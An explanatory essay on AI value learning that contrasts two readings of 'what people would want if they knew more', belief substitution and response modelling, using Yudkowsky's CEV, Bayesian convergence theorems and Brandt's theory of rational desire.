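# Extrapolating How People Respond to Evidence or Giving Them Correct Beliefs: A Choice in Value Learning

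## Why an AI might act on what people would want if they knew more

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. Some proposals in the field would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, not just on what they ask for today. This is usually called extrapolation: the AI starts from the person as they are and computes what they would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. More knowledge sounds like the least controversial of these improvements, since few people want to be wrong about facts. The phrase "if they knew more" has two readings. An AI could predict how the person would actually react to the evidence, or it could replace the person's beliefs with correct ones and work out what follows from their values.

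### Value learning

Proposals of this kind grew out of the difficulty of writing human values down. A list of everything people care about has no obvious end. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, mentions fast cars, freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have nothing obvious in common. In value learning, the AI instead infers what people value from their behaviour, words or minds. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two steps. The system first identifies which values bear on a decision, then estimates from choices, texts or conversations how a person ranks them.

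The best-known family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning. The system observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would make the behaviour sensible. To do this, it must assume something about how well people pursue what they want, usually that they do so nearly optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this a big limitation when the person is still learning how to act. Such a person's early behaviour is a poor guide to what they want.

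False beliefs cause a related problem. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. His action is the same in both cases, so a system that infers his values directly from his choice will buy him anchovies even if he wants tuna. If the system already has information that Ben hates anchovies, it can reasonably infer that he picked the wrong can, and some models do this by estimating beliefs and values together.

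### Requests that rest on mistakes

A person's request doesn't always settle what would help them, because it can rest on a mistake. LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on an online forum where much of this debate takes place, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, and you bring that because you suppose your friend would have asked for it had they known. In another version, there is orange juice, but it is poisonous. Bringing it would fulfill the request but wouldn't help your friend, who doesn't want to be poisoned.

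The debate takes its vocabulary from an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B.

Handing over box A complies with the request and leaves Fred with an empty box. Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what has gone wrong:

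- Fred is disappointed, and box B would have made him happier.
- The helper could have predicted that Fred would look back and wish he had chosen B.
- What Fred wanted all along was "the box containing the diamond", and he named box A only because of his guess.
- Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

These are different claims, about Fred's happiness, his later regret, the content of his wish and a hypothetical choice. The example feels easy because they all favour box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this fuller sense his volition, and his choice of box A his decision. He adds that anyone who finds a genie in a bottle should lock it away unless it attends to volition.

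A helper that knows Fred's volition must still decide what to do about it. It could advise Fred to change his request, open both boxes and let him look, give him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. It could also let him make his mistake, so that he learns to choose boxes more carefully. All these options start from the same view of what Fred wants, but some respect his say much more than others.

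### What Fred believes and what Fred values

Decision theory separates the two things that went into Fred's request, his credences and his utility function. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence in that outcome. According to the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

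Suppose Fred's credence that the diamond is in box A is 0.8, and that he gives a diamond a utility of 10 and an empty box a utility of 0. Box A then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and box B has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so he asks for A. If his credence in A were corrected to 0 and nothing else changed, the expected utility of box A would fall to 0 and that of box B would rise to 10. He would then ask for B, although he would value diamonds exactly as much as before.

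With p for Fred's credence that the diamond is in A, and u for his utilities, the comparison between the boxes is

EU(A) − EU(B) = (2p − 1) × (u(diamond) − u(empty box)).

The factor (2p − 1) depends only on what Fred believes, and the other factor only on what he cares about. He asks for box A whenever their product is positive. This happens if he wants the diamond and thinks it is in A, or if he dislikes diamonds and thinks it is in B, which makes both factors negative. So, as with Ben's can of anchovies, an observer cannot tell from the request alone which is true.

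An AI could therefore learn Fred's utilities perfectly and still disagree with him about the boxes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for assistance games, a formal setting in which an AI tries to maximise a human's preferences while learning what they are. If the AI forms its own beliefs and uses the human's choices to learn only their tastes, the two may make different decisions even with identical tastes. The paper counts this as a misalignment. That seems fair when Fred asks for his box, but rather odd once both boxes are open and he can see which one he prefers.

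A utility function also leaves something out. As de Font-Reaulx points out, it records that a person ranks one outcome above another, but it cannot record that they value the one because of the other. A system that has stored only "Fred prefers box A to box B" has lost the very thing it would need in order to correct the preference, namely that he cares about the box for the sake of the diamond. De Font-Reaulx would have the AI represent these links explicitly. In his example Miriam wants a flu vaccination, and she wants it only because she believes it will help her avoid the flu. Leaving aside some refinements about causation, his formula for the value she puts on vaccination comes to

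V(vaccination) = (V(no flu) − V(flu)) × (P(no flu | vaccination) − P(no flu | no vaccination)),

where V is the value Miriam places on an outcome and P is her own credence. If she came to believe, wrongly, that the vaccine did nothing, the difference between the two probabilities would be zero, and so would the value of the vaccination to her. Her dislike of the flu would be as strong as ever. Much of what people want has this form. They want a thing as a means, and the wish is only as good as the belief that connects the means to the end.

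Mistakes of this sort would matter less if they were random, because a system that learned from many people could average them out. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that the best predictor of their ratings will also predict those errors. On this view, a system that learned faithfully from human approval would acquire a slightly wrong picture of human preferences, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident in that picture.

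### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for acting on informed wishes is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for which Yudkowsky invented Fred. In 2004 he suggested that a superintelligent AI should implement humanity's CEV, which he described as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The AI would extrapolate each living person in this way, let the extrapolated people influence one another as real people do, and act where their wishes agree.

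The clause "knew more" covers the case of Fred and his diamond, but Yudkowsky did not think that single facts would be enough. He also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, and to find answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Years of such education might turn him into someone today's Fred would hardly recognise. Yet today's Fred already has some wishes that apply, since he would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system is.

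CEV uses coherence to combine different people's wishes. In an example on LessWrong's page, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but no amount of extrapolation would make them agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the choice of toppings. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counterbalance a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent, so CEV is not a plain majority vote. He also meant it as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wish turned out to be for some other procedure, or for no such AI, the system should replace itself or shut down.

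Yudkowsky no longer considers CEV a suitable goal for the first advanced AI. The LessWrong page, which he edited and whose current version dates from August 2023, recommends giving a first system a limited task and keeping CEV for a later one, if its builders are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. One reason it lists is that even terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. *AGI Ruin* calls CEV "unworkable" on a first try because what the AI would have to learn is too complicated to teach without a chance to correct mistakes. In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still offer CEV as their attempt to say whose values a superintelligence should serve. They consider the question moot for now because they think nobody can get any particular goal into an AI,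 and they would prefer governments to halt the race to superintelligence first.

This is a judgement about timing and engineering, not about the idea itself, which others still debate. The index of posts on GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, last edited in April 2026, lists a December 2025 proposal for an alternative that starts from evolutionary psychology, and an April 2026 post on whether Vladimir Putin's extrapolated wishes would be all that bad.

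### The smoker

The problem arises even when an AI is not superintelligent and serves only one user. De Font-Reaulx closes his paper with a person who values smoking because they falsely believe that it has "negligible effects" on their health, and who would not smoke without that belief. An AI deciding whether to help this person smoke could give priority to what they in fact want, or to what they would want with more accurate beliefs. He does not say which it should choose, but says that engineers and philosophers will have to work on such questions together. The philosophical works he cites here, by Bernard Williams and Peter Railton, date from 1979 and 1986, so the problem is much older than value learning.

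The smoker's wish has the same structure as Miriam's, with an extra term because smoking is also pleasant in itself. Smoking's total value to the smoker is the enjoyment plus the expected effect on health. The smoker believes the health effect is about zero, which leaves only the enjoyment. If the smoker knew the true risk, the health term would be negative, and de Font-Reaulx stipulates that it would outweigh the enjoyment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that public health work treats the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and social circumstances as well as misinformation, and treats all of these as grounds to intervene. The invented smoker has only the false belief, so we can ask what that belief alone would justify.

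The smoker's case is still harder than Fred's. Fred will discover his mistake as soon as he lifts the lid, but the smoker may not discover theirs for decades, and even then might blame an illness on something else, so a helper cannot count on later regret to vindicate the intervention. Someone who thinks smoking is harmless today has also very probably seen the evidence already, since it is printed on the packet in many countries, and has not changed their mind.

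If Fred tells another person "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", Yudkowsky thinks that person should accept Fred's decision, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He doesn't apply this rule to a genie, or to an AI with a genie's powers, which might know for certain where the diamond is and might be able to predict how Fred would respond to any argument. Suppose such an AI shows Fred all the evidence that the diamond is in box B. Fred thinks it over in his usual way and still says box A. Which box should the AI give him?

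## Two ways to compute an informed wish, and when they agree

An AI that gives Fred box B acts on what he would choose, given his values, if his beliefs were correct, while an AI that gives him box A acts on how he actually responds to the evidence. Either choice could be described as what he would want if he knew more. People who see good evidence usually draw the right conclusion from it, so the difference is easy to miss.

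### Belief substitution and response modelling

In belief substitution, the AI keeps the person's utility function U, replaces their credences P with correct credences P*, and works out which option now has the highest expected utility. With a for an option and s for a way the world might be, it picks the option that maximises

Σ P*(s) × U(a, s), summed over every s.

Replacing beliefs with correct ones is easy in the standard set-up of a decision problem, as in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), because beliefs serve there only as weights for averaging payoffs. An AI can do the same for a real person only if the person's beliefs can be separated from their values in the same way.

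If the AI has looked inside the boxes, the correct credence that the diamond is in box B is 1. If it has only indirect evidence, the best it can do is insert its own credence, say 0.97, so the result can be no better than the AI's knowledge. Fred never sees any evidence in this procedure and has no opportunity to object to it.

Response modelling starts from a model of the actual person, with their own habits of thought. The AI feeds this model evidence and arguments, lets it react as the person would, and reads off what it then chooses. Let e stand for the evidence and arguments, and let P_e and U_e be the credences and utilities that the person would have after meeting them. If the person chooses by expected utility, response modelling picks the option that maximises

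Σ P_e(s) × U_e(a, s), summed over every s.

U has a subscript here because the process may change what the person wants, and response modelling keeps that change. The formula also assumes that people choose by expected utility, which most people don't always do. A model that predicted Fred would say "box A" would be enough, even if it didn't represent any credences.

For belief substitution, the AI needs to know the person's utilities and the facts. For response modelling, it needs to know how the person thinks, and someone must also decide what to show them, in what order and for how long. When Fred has seen all the evidence and still says box A, response modelling gives him box A, while belief substitution gives him box B.

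### When the two agree

The two operations pick the same option if the evidence brings the person's beliefs close enough to the correct ones and their values stay the same. For someone who chooses by expected utility, this will happen, given enough evidence, under four conditions:

- The person updates by Bayes' rule.
- They give the truth a non-zero prior, which is the credence they start with.
- The evidence tells the hypotheses apart, so that it is more probable if the true one holds than if any rival does.
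- The person keeps the same values while learning.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A person multiplies their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A prior of zero stays at zero however large the ratio is, which is why there is a condition on priors.

Suppose Fred initially gives odds of 19 to 1 that the diamond is in box A (a credence of 95 per cent). The AI then scans the boxes and gets a result that is 100 times more probable if the diamond is in box B than if it is in box A. Fred's odds become 19 to 100, so his credence in A falls to 19/119, or 16 per cent. He assigns a utility of 10 to a diamond and 0 to an empty box, so box A now has an expected utility of 1.6 and box B 8.4, and he asks for box B. Belief substitution, which sets his credence in A to 0, also gives him box B. The scan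 leaves Fred's beliefs some way from the truth, but close enough for him to make the same choice.

How close they need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose someone has taped a gold coin to box A. Fred values the coin at 9 and may keep it if he picks that box. At a credence of 16 per cent, box A is worth 9 + 1.6 = 10.6 to him and box B is worth 8.4, so he now asks for A. With correct beliefs, he would value A at 9 and B at 10. By the standard of belief substitution, response modelling therefore gives the wrong box after one scan. After a second scan of the same strength, Fred's credence in A drops to 0.2 per cent and the two operations agree again.

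Now take away the coin and suppose that Fred reacts too weakly. He takes only the fourth root of each likelihood ratio, so he treats evidence of 100 to 1 as if it were about 3.2 to 1. His credence that the diamond is in box A then changes much more slowly:

| Scans seen | Fred using Bayes' rule | Fred using the fourth root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 16% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 66% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 38% |
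| 4 | 0.00002% | 16% |

The sluggish Fred still asks for box A after two scans and switches to box B after the third. He needs four scans to move as far as the Bayesian does with one. If the scans continue indefinitely, he too becomes almost certain of box B. So the two operations eventually agree for a person who underreacts in this steady way, even though he doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

If only two scans exist, the sluggish Fred still chooses box A after seeing both, so response modelling gives him A, though the same scans would have made a Bayesian almost certain of B. The fourth root is an invented figure, and how far real people depart from Bayes' rule is an empirical question. But the example shows that the answer from response modelling can depend on how much evidence the AI puts into the model, which the designer decides.

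### Convergence of opinion

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 supports part of the idea that careful reasoners who see the same evidence must eventually agree, whatever they believed at first. If this were always true, response modelling and belief substitution would differ only for people who reason badly or haven't yet seen enough evidence. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as the claim that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they have enough data in common.

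QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the precise version. Two agents start with different priors, watch the same endless stream of data, and update by Bayes' rule. Neither rules out any event that the other considers possible. The distance between their beliefs is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event in the stream's future. According to the theorem, each agent should be certain that this distance will shrink to zero.

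The same result applies to one person and the truth if we treat the process that generates the data as one of the two "agents". Fred's predictions will then merge with the true probabilities as long as he rules out nothing that could really happen. Any positive prior on the true hypothesis, however small, is enough, because he then gives some probability to every event that is possible on that hypothesis.

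*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the requirement is essentially necessary. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that the figure is 60 per cent. Both think any finite sequence of tosses is possible, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, and no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

Even when opinions merge, they can take a long time to do so. A QuantEcon lecture simulates a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. A sceptic starts with an 11 per cent forecast of heads and an optimist with 89 per cent. By the lecture's formula, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point after 600 tosses. But the distance between their forecasts for the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability of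 some long-run event. This remaining disagreement makes little difference to a bet on the next toss, but it could affect a bet on the coin's exact long-run frequency.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it is certain only according to the agents' own credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Gordon Belot objects that such theorems require people to be somewhat arrogant, since they must be fully confident of being good at something they typically aren't good at. The simulated coin shows that agents can be certain of something false. Both agents spread their credence smoothly over all possible frequencies, so both give zero probability to the coin's true frequency of exactly 65 per cent. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem therefore doesn't cover this coin. The agents' opinions still merge, but explaining why takes a different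 theorem.

Without conditions like these, nothing guarantees convergence. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that ideally rational agents can move further apart even when they share an infinite, growing stream of evidence.

### A Bayesian who never changes his mind

Even a Fred who updates perfectly and gives the truth a non-zero prior can stay wrong for ever. Suppose he considers three possibilities before the first scan:

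- The diamond is in box A and the scans are honest (credence 0.45).
- The diamond is in box A and someone is faking evidence for box B (0.50).
- The diamond is in box B (0.05).

His total credence in A is 95 per cent, as before. An honest scan is 100 times more likely to point to B if the diamond is in B than if it is in A. But a competent forger would produce exactly the scans that Fred would see if the diamond were in B, so Fred cannot use them to tell whether the scans are forged. After one scan, the relative weights are 0.0045 for A with honest scans, 0.50 for A with forged scans and 0.05 for B, so Fred's credence in A is 0.5045/0.5545, or 91 per cent. Further scans reduce only the first of these weights, which is already small, so his credence in A settles at 0.50/0.55, which is still 91 per cent.

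This Fred makes no mistake in his reasoning, but he doesn't learn because the evidence barely distinguishes between his hypotheses. For the other Freds, each scan favours B over A by 100 to 1. For him, the first scan favours B by less than 2 to 1, and later scans barely favour it at all. To tell him apart from the Bayesian who changed his mind after one scan, an AI would have to know why he is confident in A, not only that his confidence is 95 per cent.

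This is consistent with the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, because the theorem concerns predictions of future data. Fred and the AI come to agree completely about what the next scan will show. They disagree only about where the diamond is, which no scan will settle. If Fred could lift the lid of box A himself, and didn't suspect that the forger could fool his eyes, he would change his mind at once.

To persuade him, an AI would therefore need evidence that they both interpret the same way. For example, in an exercise from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Ann and Bob see the same measurement, but Bob thinks it reads too high by a fixed amount. They then receive further measurements that both interpret the same way. The exercise is to prove that Ann can expect each further measurement, on average, to bring Bob's estimate closer to hers.

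Some questions offer no such evidence, or offer it only too late. The smoker is in this position if they believe health authorities made up the statistics. Response modelling then returns the smoker's present wish, however many studies the AI adds to the model. Belief substitution returns the wish that fits the true risk, but it must overrule the smoker's prior suspicion of the authorities, and Bayes' rule does not forbid that suspicion. The Bayesian approach leaves the choice of prior "largely open" (*Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, 2025). Correcting how someone reasons is therefore a smaller intervention than correcting what they believe, and it may not be enough.

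### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky knew that an extrapolation might not give a clear answer, and in 2004 he proposed three measures of how an extrapolated wish can fall short. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. If the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your wish has more spread than if it can predict that you will want one, or that you won't. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. Your wish is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one.

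Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

The AI uses the three measures to decide how much weight to give an extrapolated wish. In Yudkowsky's account, spread, muddle and distance all weaken a wish for the AI to do something much faster than they weaken a wish for it to refrain. He imagines a case where our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole extrapolation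 becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

The measures differ between the two operations. Suppose the sluggish Fred might get bored after two scans or stay for a third. Response modelling then returns box A in some runs and box B in others, so there is spread in his wish. Belief substitution produces no spread, because it doesn't take his patience into account.

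Distance is harder to apply. The Bayesian Fred who needs one scan is a short distance from wanting box B, and the sluggish Fred is a little further away. The Fred who suspects forgery understands what it would mean for the diamond to be in box B, but he doesn't believe it is there, and more scans won't convince him. Yudkowsky's scale runs from ready agreement to complete incomprehension, and it has no obvious place for a claim that a person understands but will always reject.

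### What the CEV texts ask for

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* supports both belief substitution and response modelling, and does not separate them. It explains "knew more" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond, the diamond is in box B, and "if Fred knew this fact, he would predictably say" that he wants box B. The condition that Fred knows the fact fits belief substitution, because he can't know it without believing it. A Fred who has seen the evidence and remains unconvinced doesn't meet the condition. The prediction of what Fred would say fits response modelling. As long as Fred is an ordinary man who wants a diamond, the AI's builders get the same result from either method.

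Yudkowsky then describes a more awkward Fred, who adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong about this sort of thing. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says this Fred's volition is muddled.

Neither operation would lead to that verdict in its simple form. Under belief substitution, Fred's refusal doesn't matter, because the AI inserts the correct belief and finds a clear wish for box B. If response modelling stops at Fred's reaction to the evidence, the AI finds an equally clear wish for box A. The muddle appears only if the AI also predicts how Fred will react to the empty box and compares this with his earlier refusal. This is still a kind of response modelling, since the AI predicts only what Fred himself would do, but here Fred eventually learns the truth whether or not he accepted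 the evidence for it.

This Fred can't be the Bayesian who suspects forgery. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* measures information by how much it raises the expected value of a choice. At 95 per cent confidence, Fred expects 9.5 from box A. He would expect 10 if he could look first, so a look is worth 0.5 to him. Someone who cared only about the diamond would have no reason to refuse a free look, or to refuse to say what he wants if he is wrong. The Bayesian could say at once that he wants whichever box has the diamond. He would still ask for box A, but he would not be muddled in the way Yudkowsky describes.

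The first question in the list at the end of Yudkowsky's paper is how an AI could extrapolate what people would think if they knew more. He imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to approximate what would happen if someone reached into your mind, "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", and observed your opinion after fifty years of growing up. This combines belief substitution (inserting the knowledge) with response modelling (letting you think and observing the result, with both beliefs and values free to change).

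This procedure performs the two operations in sequence, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the inserted knowledge is fixed or whether a year of thought may undo it. For the Fred who suspects forgery, the answer depends on which is true. If someone inserts the belief that the diamond is in box B, he will have a conviction that he can't trace to any evidence he trusts. He wants box B if the belief must stay, but if he can revise it, he might well conclude after a year of thought that the forger had got into his head, and quite possibly want box A.

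Other passages fit one method better than the other. When Yudkowsky explains why anyone should care about extrapolated volition, he writes that CEV "passes through, and extrapolates, the human psychology of decision-making", including emotion and moral argument, which describes response modelling well. But he also expects "knew more" to make people's wishes more coherent, because some disagreements rest on different guesses about simple questions of fact. Belief substitution removes those differences by giving everyone the same correct beliefs. Response modelling removes them only where the evidence leads people's opinions to converge, and as Nielsen and Stewart show, even perfectly rational people might not converge. So Yudkowsky's expectation is much more likely to hold if the AI substitutes beliefs.

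The later account on LessWrong goes further towards substituting beliefs about facts. Its first condition is that "We knew everything the AI knew", which describes a finished state of knowledge that no one could reach by studying the evidence at a human pace. This condition makes the AI's own credences the standard. The page lists "increased knowledge" separately from "increased consideration of arguments". Increased knowledge means having more true beliefs about facts and the results of actions, while considering arguments is a process a mind has to go through. The page counts as moral progress any change in moral views that "would predictably occur" if we considered more arguments, so the AI would have to predict how we would respond to them. A natural reading is that the AI should substitute beliefs about facts and model responses to moral arguments.

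An example on the same page supports this reading for questions of fact. Two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be happy with a compromise. But they might agree to build an AI that reasons by probability theory with a preference for simple hypotheses, and have it work out the answer rather than predict what either of them would come to believe. If the AI treated the diamond in the same way, it would give box B even to the Fred who suspects forgery, because his theory about the forger is factually mistaken.

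For arguments, predicting what would change a person's mind isn't enough. A companion page on LessWrong, which presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, describes an AI that runs the extrapolation on a good model of your actual mind. But the page separates valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", using conditions that we ourselves would endorse, because the full list of things that would change your mind might include patterns of rotating spirals that hack the human brain. An AI that modelled every response would have to count the response to the spirals too.

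## The case for predicting a person's actual reactions

Rotating spirals and other tricks could distort a modelled person's reactions, so an AI needs a good reason to rely on those reactions. The main one is that the resulting wish should still belong to the person. If the AI gives box B to the Fred who suspects forgery, he can complain that this was the AI's wish and not his.

Yudkowsky pointed out that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. A programmer could imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result an extrapolation of Fred's wishes. Fred would rightly object that the leaves have nothing to do with him. The answer has to be connected to Fred, and response modelling connects it through his own way of thinking.

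### The argument from ownership

Fred's complaint rests on an argument with two premises:

- An extrapolated wish has authority over a person only if it is their own.
- It is their own only if it comes from their own way of changing their mind.

So the AI must model how the person changes their mind before it acts on the wish. Authority here means the wish gives the person a reason to accept what the AI does for them. An AI might be powerful enough to impose a wish without that authority.

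Many philosophers who think that a person's good depends on their desires accept something like the first premise. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind these views, which is that the standards we use to judge how well someone's life is going must not be "completely alien" to that person's own ends. Rosati (1995) holds that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. An informed version of her would need empathy to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what that version of her wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

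The second premise is harder to defend, because a wish can come from someone's own way of changing their mind and still be foreign to them. In *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good. Yet the labourer might have become this person in entirely his own way, by taking classes and liking them. Shemmer also describes an informed self who converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. An AI could predict the conversion perfectly and still arrive at a wish that the actual person would find unreasonable to follow.

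These examples show that the right origin isn't enough to make a wish someone's own. The premise is only that the right origin is necessary, but that is also doubtful, at least for factual beliefs. Loeb (1995) observes that we identify with our motivational natures and not with our cognitive ones. Someone who has added up their household bills wrongly doesn't feel that the correct total belongs to a stranger. The sluggish Fred cares about the diamond, but he probably doesn't care about staying sluggish. If Loeb is right, ownership is a good reason to leave Fred's desires alone but a much weaker reason to preserve his mistakes about boxes.

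Some people do care about how they form their beliefs. A scholar may take pride in never accepting a claim on authority, and a religious person may regard steadfast faith as part of who they are. Rosati objects that full information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold personal ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of a person's motivations. If so, an ideal of thinking for oneself would count too, and an AI that overrode it would override something the person values. But this argument protects a way of thinking only in people who value it, so it doesn't help Fred if he underrates scans out of habit.

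In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch raised a different difficulty for theories on which a person's responses make things valuable. If the responses settle what is valuable, it is unclear why anyone should first improve them by adding information. Enoch compares this to checking a watch's battery, which we do because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and nobody would need to check the battery. The passage is quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*.

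The same question applies to response modelling. If Fred's reactions determine what he wants, his present request for box A is already a reaction, so there seems to be no need to show him any scans. If his reactions are only a guide to what he wants, as a watch is to the time, the AI may correct them when they are wrong. A defender could answer that Fred wants to look at the scans before he chooses. That is a good reason to show them to him, but he presumably wants to look in order to find the diamond, which is also a reason to correct him if he misreads them.

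### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, developed the fullest philosophical version of response modelling in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people would desire after a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took from therapeutic practice only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. The name is misleading because Brandt didn't mean any existing school of therapy.

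The procedure applies to things that a person wants or dislikes for their own sake. To identify such a desire, the person ignores the thing's probable consequences and sees whether the desire persists. They then repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would disappear.

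A single fact can end Fred's wish for box A, so the wish is too simple to need the procedure. Brandt was interested in desires that don't depend so obviously on a belief. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the typical target as an idiosyncratic association from childhood. For example, someone bitten by a dog at age four might dislike all dogs as an adult. The dislike may fade if they often remind themselves how gentle most dogs are, especially when they meet one.

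Brandt also claimed that his procedure assumes no values, and called it "value-free reflection" (Velleman, 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*). Sennett explains that this is why Brandt excluded much of what real therapists do. The therapist may not rely on prestige, use evaluative language, offer rewards, threaten punishments or artificially relax the patient, since any of these could bring in someone else's values. For example, the therapist may tell a patient who fears dogs how seldom they bite, but may not call the fear silly.

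If this worked, it would satisfy the ownership argument, because the facts would come from outside and everything else would come from the person. Norman Daniels, one of the critics Sennett discusses, finds both demands in Brandt. On his reading, Brandt requires justification in ethics to rest on facts and logic alone, and also requires a moral code to appeal to what the person desires or would rationally desire. Daniels calls the second demand the disalienation constraint and thinks Brandt cannot consistently meet both.

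However, the procedure models only half of a person's reaction. In Brandt's early definition, a desire is irrational if it would not survive "vivid awareness of knowable propositions", and nobody can be aware that the diamond is in box B while believing that it's in box A. Brandt therefore assumes that the person accepts the facts, and asks what would then happen to their desires. He doesn't ask whether their own habits of thought would have led them to accept the facts. To apply his test to the Fred who suspects forgery, an AI would first have to give him the correct belief. So Brandt's theory supports modelling how people's desires respond to knowledge, but not how their beliefs respond to evidence. This fits Loeb's observation about what we identify with.

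Brandt also accepted that some desires are so firmly learned at an early age that no amount of reflection will remove them, and he says that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett considers this a serious mistake. By this test, a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger has a rational desire to eat, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his job, family and friends has a rational desire to drink. In severe psychosis, where facts and logic have no effect, every desire would pass. Sennett thinks the problem arises because Brandt considers only how a person does or would respond to the facts, not how they should.

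Belief substitution doesn't solve this problem either. The alcoholic already knows what drinking has done to him, so correcting his beliefs leaves his craving among his utilities. De Font-Reaulx's smoker, by contrast, would stop if they knew the truth. To discount the alcoholic's craving, an AI would need to consider something else, such as his own wish not to have it. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" covers such wishes.

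### Facts that change desires by mere causation

Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that picturing facts vividly can change what people want without giving them any reason to want something else. Suppose a guest at a dinner party repeatedly pictures the innards of the other people at the table, accurately and in great detail, and no longer wants to dine in company. By Brandt's test, the guest's original wish to dine in company was irrational. But the guest knew all along that people have innards, and has discovered nothing wrong with dining in company.

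Brandt could reply that facts about the innards are not relevant, but he would then need a standard of relevance. If a fact is relevant whenever thinking about it changes the desire, these facts are relevant. If a fact is relevant only when it is a reason to change the desire, someone must judge what counts as a reason, and Brandt wanted a procedure that required no such judgement.

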